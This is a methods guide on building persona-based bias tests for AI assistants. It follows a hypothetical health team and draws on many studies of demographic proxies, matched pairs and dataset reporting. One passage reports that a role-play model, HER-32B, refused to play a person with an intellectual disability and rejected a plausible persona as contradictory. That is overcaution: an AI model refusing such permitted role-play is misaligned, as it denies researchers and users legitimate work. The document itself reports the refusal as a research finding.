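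In products that remember users, details a model invents about them can persist. In a small trial with two personas and eight rounds of conversation, the average number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's memory grew from 18.5 to 125. One of these was an "urban professional lifestyle", which the model kept even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models were instructed to preserve earlier attributes, which inflates the totals, but GPT-5.4 nano barely added any under the same instructions.

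A narrow task may prevent such additions. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) counted demographic markers, such as greetings or text in another language, in models' answers to programming requests. Answers to Brazilian personas contained 1.77 markers on average, while answers to neutral personas contained almost none. For code, leaving out the demographics seems to have removed these visible markers.

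### Testing what a persona reveals

To look for proxies on a larger scale, the health team can replace the colleague with a separate model that guesses the omitted attributes of each neutral persona. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) uses this technique for another purpose, to sort personas into demographic groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads a record of a person's behavior and picks from fixed options for 11 attributes, such as four age ranges, with a confidence score for each. In a pilot study, its high-confidence guesses were much more accurate, at 81% in one comparison. The health team should add "cannot tell" to the options so that the model does not have to guess.

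The team can then compare the guesses with the attributes it removed from the original personas. Suppose 120 of the 200 originals were women. Always guessing "woman" would be right 60% of the time, so the baseline is 60% rather than 50%. If the model gets 150 right, or 75%, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the rewritten personas still contain clues to sex.

Overall accuracy can hide a leak when a group is small. Suppose 20 of the 200 originals were Pakistani. The model labels 30 personas as Pakistani, 15 of them correctly, and misses the other five Pakistani personas. It is right about 180 of 200, or 90%, the same score it would get by always answering "not Pakistani". But it labels 75% of the Pakistani personas as Pakistani and only 8.3% of the rest, which is nine times the rate. A persona it labels as Pakistani has a 50% chance of being Pakistani, compared with 10% for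 a persona picked at random. The team should report both the 75% and the 8.3% figures for each group.

The same problem weakens the evidence from real conversations. Kimi was less accurate on ethnicity than it would have been by always guessing the most common group, but it could still have identified some minority users much more often than chance.

If the team wrote its personas without demographics from the start, it has no correct answers to compare with the model's guesses, but it can still count the guesses. If the model labels nearly every night worker a woman and nearly every day worker a man, working hours act as a proxy for sex in that model, whether or not the link exists in reality.

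### Changing the revealing details

*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) uses the guessing test to remove clues from a text. One model guesses the author's attributes, a second model rewrites the passages that led to the guesses, and the process repeats. Three rounds reduced the accuracy of the guesses from 66.3% to 45.3%, which means many clues remained. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to guess, rewrite and judge whether the new text is readable and keeps its meaning. The health team needs the meaning preserved because a rewrite that removes the ibuprofen would protect the persona's identity but ruin the test.

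Before removing a detail, the team can vary it and see what changes. Suppose it replaces "I can only see a doctor in the late afternoon" with "I can't get an appointment for two weeks". If the guesses become less accurate and the advice stays sound, the new wording is better. If the advice changes in a way the clinician's notes do not justify, the detail was affecting the answer when it shouldn't have. The topic study suggests testing every detail this way, even those that reveal nothing about the person's group, because a model can react directly to an irrelevant detail.

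The team also needs to check what the answers assume. A separate model can list each claim about the user and mark it as stated, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or an invention. Sun and colleagues used these categories, and their judging model agreed with a human annotator on 90% of 400 claims. The assistant should not classify its own claims, because Qwen3-8B classed only 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judging model classed 49% of them that way.

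Some assumptions show only in what a response leaves out, so there are no words to flag. Ibuprofen is not usually recommended during pregnancy, so an assistant that recommends it without mentioning this may have assumed that the user is a man. The clinician should list the warnings that a user of unknown sex or age needs, so that the team can check responses for missing ones. A good answer can ask whether the user could be pregnant or cover both cases, as in "If you could be pregnant, check with a pharmacist first."

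Indirect requests can reveal assumptions that ordinary questions do not. The team could ask the assistant to write a short story about the user's visit to the doctor, repeat the request many times and count the names and pronouns. The results would show the model's defaults, but not how much they affect its medical advice.

### Why some proxies have to stay

A detail is a clue to a group if it is more or less common in that group than outside it, and nearly all details are clues to at least one protected attribute. For example, migraine is more common in women than in men, and regular use of several medicines is more common in older people. Even the question is a clue, since different groups tend to ask about different things. This may be one reason why simulated answers in the SCOPE study still varied slightly with demographics after the researchers removed demographics from the personas.

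A system could drop the models' unsupported claims and keep more than half of the text, because about a quarter of the claims restated known facts and roughly another third were reasonable inferences. Sun and colleagues go too far when they cite the first figure to argue that eliminating unsupported inference would mean eliminating personalization. Their argument applies better to the persona itself, because removing every proxy from the headache persona would also remove the details about sleep, medicine and symptoms that the advice depends on.

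A sensible rule is to remove details that are revealing but irrelevant, and to keep relevant ones in the least revealing wording. If the team kept deleting details until the guessing model did no better than chance, only "Should I see a doctor, or can I wait?" might be left. That is the no-persona baseline, and the assistant would answer it for the user it assumes by default.

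## Keeping protected attributes when the purpose requires them

The health team cannot use its neutral personas to check whether its assistant gives wheelchair users worse advice, because none of the personas mentions a wheelchair. The main objection to neutral design is that a test that never mentions disability, race or religion cannot detect unequal treatment based on them.

Other tests show problems the team could miss. *AccessEval* (2025) compared answers to ordinary questions and to versions that mention a disability. When the question mentioned a mobility impairment, answer quality fell by more than 42%. The answers often relied on outdated assumptions and failed to suggest suitable accommodations. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, seven models judged whether medical claims were true. With some ways of signaling gender, they were over five percentage points less accurate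 for non-binary users than for men.

The second part of the objection is that a model may assume an unmarked persona belongs to the majority. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess users' race from their questions. When the prompt contained no clue, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B guessed "White" almost every time, although "Unknown" was an option. GPT-5.2 chose "Unknown" by default. If the team's assistant behaves like the first two models, the neutral test mainly shows how the assistant treats people it assumes are White.

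### Persona collapse in The Chameleon's Limit

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, kept sensitive attributes because, they explain, social simulations often specify them and leaving them out would hide the failures they wanted to measure. Their personas have 26 attributes, including disability, medical history, criminal record and sexual orientation. They drew 2,000 random combinations and removed impossible ones, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual ones. This left 1,144 personas.

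Eight models answered a 44-item personality test as each persona, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers compared the personality answers with those of 2,058 Americans. They found what they call persona collapse, in which a model given many different personas produces a population with too little of the variety found among real people.

One of their measures, coverage, draws a neighborhood around each real person's set of answers that reaches the most similar other people. Coverage is the share of these neighborhoods that contain at least one simulated person. It was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.06 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers varied a great deal, but mostly outside the range of real people's answers. Creating more personas did not solve the problem, and further training on fictional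 characters reduced Llama's coverage to 0.16.

The models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated them. The researchers took the difference in average scores between personas assigned a high level of a trait and those assigned a low level, then divided it by the typical spread within a group. The result was 13.7 for Qwen3-32B, whereas the same calculation gives about 2.6 for real people split at the median of a normally distributed trait.

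These results support the objection less than they first appear to. Most of them concern personality, so personas that have personality traits but no protected attributes could collapse in the same way. Protected and other demographic attributes explained very little of the variation in the moral judgments.

The best evidence for including sensitive attributes comes from HER-32B, another role-play model, which sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping vulnerable groups. Personas that never mention disability could not have revealed this. The model also rejected the persona of an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness as contradictory, although Xiao and colleagues point out that neurotic and disagreeable accountants exist.

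An attribute included in a prompt does not always appear in the answer. On average, the self-introductions stated the persona's country 86% of the time, age 30% and social class 23%. The figure for gender was 89%, but it may be much too high. The program searched for strings of letters such as "he" followed by a space. The description suggests that it also searched inside words, in which case it counted every "the" as a sign of a male persona.

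### A rule for choosing

Most persona-conditioned prompts are written for purposes other than finding unequal treatment. *Whose Personae?* sorted 63 studies by their main task and found that only 18% dealt with bias or fairness. Another 44% dealt with personalization, 22% with robustness, such as keeping a persona consistent in conversation, and 16% with a specific field such as healthcare. A protected attribute that a prompt does not need gives the model a basis for stereotyping without helping to answer the research question.

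Before creating any personas, the team writes down the conclusion it wants to be able to draw. If that conclusion has to name a protected attribute, the personas need the attribute, and otherwise they should omit it. For example, the personas need to include disability if the conclusion is "The assistant gives wheelchair users advice they can follow," but they don't need a protected attribute if it is "The assistant changes its advice when someone takes ibuprofen every day."

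The rule also covers attributes that change the right answer. A team cannot conclude that an assistant warns pregnant users about ibuprofen unless some of the users in its test are pregnant. Many population simulations also fall under the rule, since a study of how women and men would vote needs to include both. In the SCOPE study, the influence of demographics on GPT-4o's answers was closest to the human level with the full profile, which stated every demographic attribute.

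The team should apply the rule to one attribute at a time. For example, a test of how the assistant treats disabled people doesn't need to mention anyone's religion. The team can keep its 200 neutral personas for the main test and build a small second set to look for unequal treatment.

### Matched pairs

The second set should contain matched pairs, such as a wheelchair user and an otherwise identical person who walks. For origin, the team can make two copies of the night worker who takes ibuprofen, adding "I am British Pakistani" to one and "I am White British" to the other.

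The test should also keep the unmarked copy of each persona, which doesn't mention ethnic origin. People seldom mention that they belong to the majority, so telling a health assistant "I am White British" is itself unusual. If the assistant recommends a doctor in 60% of answers to the unmarked personas, 71% to the British Pakistani ones and 70% to the White British ones, then mentioning origin changes the advice, but which origin hardly matters. If the figures were 60%, 71% and 61%, the assistant would be treating British Pakistani users differently. Comparing only the unmarked and British Pakistani personas could not distinguish these cases.

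*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) tests whether models talk down to disabled people. The researchers put 500 questions to five models, both without a disclosure and with each of 26 statements that reveal a disability, which gave 65,000 pairs of answers to compare. The statements mention assistive technology such as JAWS, a program that reads the screen aloud, to signal that the user is technically competent. This makes an oversimplified answer harder to excuse as a response to the person's needs.

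Identical answers are not always fair. If the assistant tells everyone with back pain to walk for half an hour a day, it gives the wheelchair user advice they cannot follow. The clinician should therefore also note where the answers within a pair ought to differ.

How a prompt signals the attribute can also change the result. Tonneau and colleagues signaled race with a first name, a direct statement, an earlier conversation or a translation into African American English. They used 14.8 million prompts that asked for health, salary or legal advice. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave statistically significant racial differences in opposite directions. A test with a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, and with so many prompts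 even a tiny difference can be significant. But a team that used only one signal could easily misidentify the disadvantaged group.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* also found that results depended on how the attribute was signalled. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, results differed significantly between groups in 20 when the user's message stated the attribute directly, but in only one when the signal was a name in the hidden instructions. Real people's earlier conversations, the most natural of the signals, led to significant differences in nine. Direct statements may therefore overstate the unequal treatment that users meet in practice, while names may miss some of it. The team should use at least two signals and report each result separately.

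### Drawing the attributes before writing the text

Matched pairs work well for a small test, but a developer may want a thousand varied personas that state their protected attributes. *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) describes a way to create them without letting a model decide who has which job. The developer writes a file that lists the possible values of each attribute and their probabilities. A program draws the values, and a model then turns them into a description. One persona in the paper is a 22-year-old Hispanic woman from Spain who lives in Africa, works as a research assistant and sails.

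The researchers tested the method on 1,000 personas. A model first discarded combinations of values it classified as contradictory. After the descriptions were written, a model checked each one against the drawn values. The researchers kept a persona only if its description stated or implied at least 90% of those values. They then counted the adjectives in the descriptions of men and women.

| Adjective | Uses for men | Uses for women | Share of men's adjectives (%) | Share of women's adjectives (%) |
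|---|---|---|---|---|
| dynamic | 151 | 297 | 2.54 | 4.60 |
| vibrant | 295 | 396 | 4.97 | 6.14 |
| resilient | 45 | 110 | 0.76 | 1.71 |
| strong | 114 | 167 | 1.92 | 2.59 |
| financial | 75 | 46 | 1.26 | 0.71 |
| diverse | 486 | 457 | 8.18 | 7.09 |

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues call these differences marginal because none exceeds about two percentage points. But any single adjective makes up only a small share of the total, so the ratio is more informative. "Resilient" was more than twice as common for women, a gap large enough to pass the marked-words test and harder to explain by the draw itself than some other differences may be. For example, "Hispanic" appeared 102 times for men and 75 times for women, perhaps because the program happened to draw more Hispanic men.

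Drawing the attributes first therefore controls who is in the dataset but not how the model describes them. The researchers suggest drawing personality or tone as well, pairing women more often with fields associated with men, and adjusting the file after each count of adjectives. They did not test these remedies, and the second could replace one link between sex and occupation with another. The consistency check is another weak point, as it was in *PERSONA*, because a model like HER-32B would discard the neurotic accountant.

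The team can avoid the wording problem by listing attributes instead of having a model write a description, which might call someone "resilient". *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) presents each persona as a list of 31 attributes of a real respondent to the European Social Survey, in a fixed order. The researchers used a list because they wanted to measure how predictable a model's answers are, and a description written by the model would have added its own coherence.

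### Names, labels and interviews

When a model must play a member of a particular group, the form of the prompt affects how much the model stereotypes. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared nine types of prompt, combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of signaling the group. A prompt can assign the role directly ("You are..."), ask the model to think of such a person, or present the persona's details as answers already given in an interview. It can signal the group with an ordinary label ("a Hispanic woman"), with categories ("a person of gender 'female'") or with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").

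The researchers tested these prompts on five open models and 15 groups, one for each combination of five races or ethnicities and three genders. The models wrote descriptions of themselves and social media bios, and answered 100 questions from surveys of Americans. The survey task covered only eight groups, because the survey data had no non-binary or Middle Eastern category.

The table shows the average effect of using names instead of labels, and of using the interview format instead of a direct instruction. Marked words are those that set a group apart from White or male personas. Fewer marked words and more variety within a group are better. Survey distance measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the real group's, so a negative number is an improvement. Effects in parentheses are not statistically significant.

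| Model | Marked words, names | Marked words, interview | Variety, names | Variety, interview | Survey distance, names | Survey distance, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | +0.068 | (+0.009) | (0.000) | (−0.002) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | +0.021 | +0.041 | +0.005 | −0.019 |
| OLMo-2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | +0.034 | +0.030 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | +0.036 | +0.018 | (+0.003) | −0.009 |
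| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | +0.068 | (+0.006) | (+0.001) | −0.006 |

Names and interviews reduced marked words in every model. For example, fewer Black personas described themselves with words such as "resilience" and "strength". Names also increased variety in every model. The results were similar when the researchers measured variety separately for each surname, so the increase did not come only from using ten surnames per group. Categories reduced marked words too, though less than names did, which is mildly encouraging for personas written as lists.

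The survey results are less impressive. The interview format brought four of the five models closer to real answers, but names helped only one and made another slightly worse. The paper's summary credits both methods with better agreement, which overstates the benefit of names. The improvements were also small. Random answers have a distance of 0.25 from the real ones, and the best model, OLMo-2 7B, averaged 0.13. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 did no better than random answers with most prompts, partly because they were too certain. Llama gave a single answer a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases.

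When an English prompt used a label to ask OLMo-2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, the model failed to use English in 98.8% of its self-descriptions, compared with 0.0% when the prompt used surnames.

Gemma 3 often dropped the role and answered as an AI assistant, particularly in interviews with non-binary personas, and in some combinations it did so every time. The researchers removed these answers before measuring stereotyping, so a prompt type can show little stereotyping in the remaining answers and still be useless for some groups. Of the 47 earlier papers they reviewed, only four used interviews and four used names, while 30 assigned the role directly and 26 used labels.

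### Why names can both reduce and cause stereotyping

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* finds that names lead to less stereotyping than explicit labels, which is compatible with withholding names, as *VERA-MH* does. A name is a weaker demographic signal than a label, but a stronger one than giving no signal at all, which is the alternative in *VERA-MH*. If "Ms. Garcia" leads to fewer stereotypes than "a Hispanic woman", a persona with neither may well lead to fewer still.

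Results from Tonneau and colleagues suggest that names may lead to less stereotyping partly because models often fail to infer the group from them. Llama 3.1 8B identified Black users 99.4% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 5–11% of the time from a first name. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 99.3% when race was stated and 9–36% from a name, depending on the list of names. Models can also infer the wrong group. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, a model given the name Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a surname meant to suggest a Black American, described a history enthusiast from Paris.

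A persona that does not need to belong to a group should have neither a group label nor a name. If a model has to play a member of a group, a surname or an interview is worth trying before a plain label, provided the team checks that the model recognizes the group. In a test for unequal treatment, a name alone is too weak, because the test cannot measure how a model treats a group it did not recognize.

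### Review by members of the group

Someone who belongs to the group can notice problems that none of these measures detects. Tonneau and colleagues had a model translate their questions into African American English and asked a native speaker to check the translations. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* drew on advice from the organization Queer in AI about names and other signals for non-binary personas. It used names common among both men and women, but called those personas "unisex" because such a name does not show that someone is non-binary.

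For the health team, a wheelchair user could judge whether people would mention the wheelchair when asking about a headache, whether the wording assumes something false, and whether the clinician's expected answers are practical. Mentioning the wheelchair where a real user wouldn't may lead to an unnatural answer. *Whose Personae?* found that 60% of the reviewed studies used entirely artificial interactions that were unlikely to reflect how people use these models. The team should ask more than one reviewer, since neither one person nor one persona can represent a whole group.

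### What to report with a released dataset

A developer who downloads the team's personas later will not know why some mention origin and most do not. Researchers often leave out this kind of information. *Whose Personae?* reviewed 63 studies and found that only 35% discussed whether their personas represented anyone. A third reused an existing dataset unchanged, so any gaps in its documentation carried over to the new study. Most papers linked to supplementary material, but some of it contained only sample prompts or incomplete scripts. Because of these gaps, the reviewers assessed the papers instead of comparing the datasets directly.

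Their checklist covers the application, the population, the source of the data, how closely the test resembles real use, whether others can reproduce it, and how far its results generalize. The reviewers recommend releasing the complete dataset with the distribution of its attributes, and stating which parts a model wrote. They also ask researchers to describe how their own backgrounds might have influenced the design, which none of the 63 papers did.

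The checklist asks which demographic attributes a dataset includes. A release should also list those it omits on purpose, so that nobody mistakes a neutral dataset for evidence of equal treatment. The health team's record could look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Main set | Matched set |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To test whether advice changes with relevant circumstances | To test whether advice changes with disability or origin |
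| Population | Adults in Britain who ask health questions in English; not a representative sample | Same |
| Personas | 200 | 10 from the main set, each in 7 versions |
| Attributes included | Sleep, working hours, medicines, symptoms, access to care | The same, plus wheelchair use or walking, and British Pakistani or White British origin, stated or suggested by a surname |
| Attributes omitted | All protected attributes, names, job titles and cities | All other protected attributes, first names, job titles and cities |
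| Source | Circumstances from the clinician's notes, drawn at random; no model-written text | Same, with wording reviewed by two wheelchair users and two British Pakistani readers |
| Prompts | 200 × 50 questions = 10,000, plus the no-persona baseline | 7 × 10 × 50 questions × 3 wordings × 3 runs = 31,500 |
| Results | A separate model guessed the sex of the original persona correctly for 75%, against 60% for always guessing "woman" | Doctor recommended in 60% of unmarked, 71% of British Pakistani and 70% of White British answers; 60% and 61% with surnames |
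| Not suitable for | Finding unequal treatment of groups | Estimating how common any opinion or condition is |

The seven versions are the unmarked persona, two for mobility, two for stated origin and two for surnames. The record should also include the assistant's model version, the date of the test and the full text of every prompt, including hidden instructions. Without these, another team that gets different results cannot tell whether the assistant has changed or the prompts were different.
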